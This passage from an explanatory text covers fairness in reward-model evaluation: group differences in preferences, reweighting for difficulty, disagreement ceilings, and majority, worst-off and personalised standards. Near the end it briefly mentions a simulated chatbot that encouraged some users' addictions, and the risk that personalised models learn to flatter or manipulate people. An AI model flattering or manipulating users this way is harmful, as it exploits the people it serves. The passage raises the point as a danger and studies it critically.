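A test can also leave out the responses that a group wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses in a pair are secular, a reward model can predict everyone's choice correctly without anyone learning what the religious users wanted. This is a realistic problem, because when the researchers sampled four responses to each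 everyday prompt from the same language model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out when a gap is to be expected. They don't treat group membership itself as a cause. Instead, some unobserved factor, such as living conditions, varies between groups and affects the inputs or the outcome. Their four basic diagrams can be put in words, here with examples from chatbots:

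| Diagram | What differs between groups | Example | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but the same input leads to the same outcome | One group asks more legal questions, but everyone judges a given pair alike | The mix of inputs |
| Outcome shift | The outcome for the same input | One group prefers short answers and the other long ones | Neither mix alone |
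| Label shift | How common each outcome is | Malicious requests are more common in one group, but look the same in both | The mix of outcomes |
| Presentation shift | How the same outcome appears in the input | Equally good answers appear in two dialects | Neither mix alone |

The last column applies to models that do not receive the group as an input. In the first two diagrams, the input affects the outcome, as when people read two responses and then choose. In the last two, the outcome affects the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. Most preference data fit the first two diagrams. Real data often combine several kinds of difference.

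If selection into the data depends on both the outcome and the group, even a perfect predictor for the selected data can be wrong about everyone else, and the selected data alone can't reveal the error. Selection can also distort preference tests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original public release of the HelpSteer2 preference data left out pairs with high disagreement. Under such a rule, a group whose members often disagree would lose many of its hard pairs, so the model would appear to serve it better than it does.

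### Reweighting for difficulty

If groups differ only in their mix of pairs, an evaluator can compare them as if the mix were the same. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs from each of two groups:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 95% | 65% | 89% |
| Group B | 400 | 600 | 95% | 65% | 77% |

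The raw gap is 12 points. With group B's mix, group A's accuracy would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%, so the gap after reweighting is zero.

The method that Pfohl and colleagues recommend compares a group with the whole population instead of with another group. The evaluator chooses a control variable, here difficulty, and weights every pair in the data by the probability that a pair of that difficulty comes from the group. Then

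adjusted gap = group's accuracy − weighted accuracy of the whole population

For group B, the weight is 400/1,200 = 1/3 for an easy pair and 600/800 = 3/4 for a hard one. This gives the 1,200 easy pairs a total weight of 400 and the 800 hard pairs a total weight of 600, which matches B's mix. The weighted accuracy is 77%, and the adjusted gap is again zero. If the adjusted gap differed from zero by more than sampling error, difficulty would not fully explain the original gap.

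An adjusted gap can look small because the group is compared with a population that includes it. Suppose the reward model's accuracy on B's hard pairs is 55% instead of 65%. B's overall accuracy is then 71%, six points below A's reweighted 77%. But B supplies three-quarters of all the hard pairs, so the population's accuracy on those falls to 57.5%. Its weighted accuracy is therefore 72.5%, and the adjusted gap is only 1.5 points. Comparing B directly with A shows the difference better, but each of A's hard pairs must then count six times as much as each of its easy ones. If A had only five hard pairs, those five would determine most of the result. Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population because it avoids such extreme weights.

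The result also depends on who decides which pairs are hard. An evaluator who calls a pair hard whenever the reward model gets it wrong can explain away any gap. Using other reward models' errors is little better if all the models lack training data in the same dialect. Ratings from people who know the subject and the dialect are a safer measure. Translated pairs avoid the problem because both versions contain the same questions.

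Even with a good measure of difficulty, reweighting can't show whether a reward model's accuracy is low because the pairs are hard or because the model was badly trained. Suppose the hard pairs are medical questions on which 95% of doctors would agree, and the reward model is 65% accurate because its training data contained little medicine. The adjusted gap is still zero, although a better model could raise accuracy on these questions by 30 points. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, an arbitrarily bad model that ignores group membership passes the test as easily as the best possible one.

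### Why an explained gap can still matter

Reweighting does not change the answers users receive. In the first version of the example, the reward model ranks 23% of group B's pairs wrongly and 11% of group A's. People in group B are worse served, even if the reward model would do just as badly on anyone else's hard questions.

Reweighting is still useful because it suggests what to fix. If the adjusted gap is zero, that suggests the raw gap comes from the hard pairs rather than from something specific to group B. If more training data raised accuracy on hard pairs from 65% to 80%, group B's overall accuracy would rise by nine points and group A's by three, halving the raw gap. An evaluator should report both gaps, because the raw gap shows which group the model serves worse and the adjusted gap helps to find the cause. Reporting only the adjusted gap could hide a real disadvantage.

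### The ceiling set by disagreement

If 70% of annotators prefer one response, a model that gives each response the same score for every annotator can match at most 70% of their labels on that pair. More generally, if a share q of annotators prefer the first response, the model's maximum accuracy on the pair is the larger of q and 1 − q, and its maximum accuracy on a slice is the average of these values over the slice's pairs.

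Suppose the accuracy ceiling is 95% for mathematics and 65% for poetry, and a reward model scores 88% on mathematics and 64% on poetry. The model is 24 points less accurate on poetry, but its poetry score is one point below the ceiling and its mathematics score is seven points below, so only the mathematics score has much room to improve.

The ceiling depends on what counts as the correct label. If the label is the majority vote of five annotators instead of one person's choice, a model that always picks the response with 70% support is right about 84% of the time, because the majority of a small panel usually matches the majority of the population. Evaluators should therefore not compare accuracy on a slice that has one label per pair with accuracy on a slice that has majority labels.

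Annotator agreement varies a lot between kinds of judgement. In three of the content moderation datasets that Lai and colleagues used, texts had an average of 5.5 to 5.9 annotators each. The annotators were unanimous on 36.3% of texts when they rated violence, 11.4% when they rated acceptability and 1.9% when they rated hate speech. The texts and rating scales also differed, so the topic alone may not explain the gap in agreement.

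### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

An evaluator can estimate the ceiling by having several people judge each pair. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated designs on nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography. The designers split 3–2 on 46.6% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 5–0 on 17.3%. On average, the more popular design got 74.1% of the votes, and Zhu and colleagues use this share as a ceiling. It ranged from 72.3% for colour harmony to 76.7% for whether the text in the design was right.

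This figure is too high as a ceiling for predicting another designer's choice, because each vote helps decide which design counts as more popular. If all five designers had chosen by coin toss, the more popular design would still have received about 69% of the votes on average. With three designers the figure would be 75%, and with ten it would be 62%. Having fewer labels per pair can therefore, by itself, make a slice's ceiling look higher.

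Predicting each designer's vote from the other four avoids this circularity. With a 2–2 tie counted as half right, this gives an accuracy of about 60% on the published splits. That probably underestimates the ceiling, since four votes don't always reveal the more popular design. The rate at which two designers agreed, 57.6%, gives an upper limit. If a share q of people prefer one design, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q were the same for every pair of designs, the ceiling would be about 70%, and if q varied, the average ceiling would be lower. The true ceiling is therefore probably between 60% and 70%.

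By the same formula, when 70% of people prefer one response, two people agree only 58% of the time. A model can still match 70% of the labels by choosing the preferred response, so agreement between two people is not a ceiling on the model's accuracy.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how uncertain a ceiling can be with few labels. On average, about 3.4 annotators labelled the emotions in each text. With seven categories of emotion, the estimated share of unavoidable errors ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. Inoshita recommends using separate annotators to set the ceiling and to test the model, and reporting a range instead of a single figure. More labels would also help, and the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues published includes more than 2,500 sets of responses with at least ten annotators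 each.

Some disagreement comes from careless labelling and could be avoided, but carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators had clearly different preferences on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or to prompts with several reasonable interpretations. Response length played a part in about 40% of cases.

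A reward model can have low accuracy on pairs that people disagree about without being at fault, but its predictions on those pairs shouldn't be confident. When most MultiPref annotators called a pair a tie, a large Skywork reward model gave its preferred response an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% when people agreed on a winner. A well-calibrated model would have given a probability close to 50% on the ties. An evaluator who finds low accuracy in a slice where people disagree should check calibration there before concluding that the reward model is sound.

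### When groups want different things

A ceiling calculated from everyone's labels can hide a conflict between groups. Suppose 70% of users belong to a group that always prefers short answers, and the other 30% always prefer long ones. The overall ceiling is 70% for a reward model that doesn't know which group the user belongs to, but 100% for one that does. The 30-point difference comes from missing information about the user, not from unavoidable disagreement.

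An evaluator can find such a conflict by having both groups judge the same pairs, or by training a second reward model that also receives the group as an input. If the second model is more accurate on new data, group membership helps predict preferences even when the text is known. Pfohl and colleagues made this comparison on US census data. For nearly every group, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance. It made less difference to predictions of who earned over $50,000.

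Zhu and colleagues used another test for conflict. They counted cycles, in which a panel's majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle for 21.1% of their prompts, but the observed rate was between 6.2% and 15.0%, depending on the criterion. They concluded that the designers had a weak shared taste and did not form factions. However, the test can't rule out factions. If three designers always voted for one ranking and two for its opposite, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. A better test would be whether the same designers vote together from pair to pair.

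When preferences do conflict, a single reward model learns an average weighted by each group's share of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower limit on how far this average must be from what a group wants:

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − s) / 4D

Here s is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that represent each response. The minimum mismatch grows as the group gets smaller.

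Their first experiment is weaker evidence of an unavoidable conflict. The majority cared about whether film reviews were positive, and the minority cared about whether they were short. A small language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short. But each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted, so short, positive reviews could have satisfied both. Before concluding that a conflict is unavoidable, an evaluator should check whether some response would satisfy every group.

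### Whose preferences should count?

Researchers have proposed at least three standards for real conflicts. Under a majority standard, the policy should give the response that most people prefer to each alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defends this standard and argues that ordinary RLHF can violate it. This can happen because, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses in the same order as a Borda count, which rewards a high average position.

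Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to both B and C. But B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a reward model fitted to all the comparisons scores B higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a solution, called a maximal lottery, for cases where no response beats all the others. It picks responses at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would have majority support against the mixture on average.

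The main objection to majority rule is that the same minority can lose every time. In the example, A is the last choice of two people out of five, while B is nobody's last choice, so it isn't obvious that choosing B is a mistake.

Chakraborty and colleagues favour a worst-off standard. They estimate a separate reward for each group and train the policy to maximise the lowest one. This protects small groups, but it can make everyone else much worse off for a small gain. If one policy satisfies 90% of a large group and 50% of a small one, and another satisfies 52% of each, the second is better by the worst-off standard, even if the small group is 2% of users. The standard also requires comparing reward levels between groups, and preference pairs don't determine those levels.

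The third option is to give different groups or individuals their own reward models. Gârbacea argues for individual models, because a policy that adapts to each person can serve minorities without making the majority worse off. A separate model for each country would not achieve this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied widely within every country.

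The main objection to personal reward models is that a system that learns what someone likes can also learn how to flatter or manipulate them. The simulated chatbot that encouraged only some users' addictions had adapted very well to individual preferences. Gârbacea accepts this danger and proposes limits. Tone, length and level of detail could vary freely, sensitive topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone.

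This division is also useful for interpreting gaps. If a reward model favours answers that are too long for one group's taste, the developer has to either choose between standards or personalise the length. If it favours wrong answers about medicines more often for one group, none of the three standards justifies accepting the gap.
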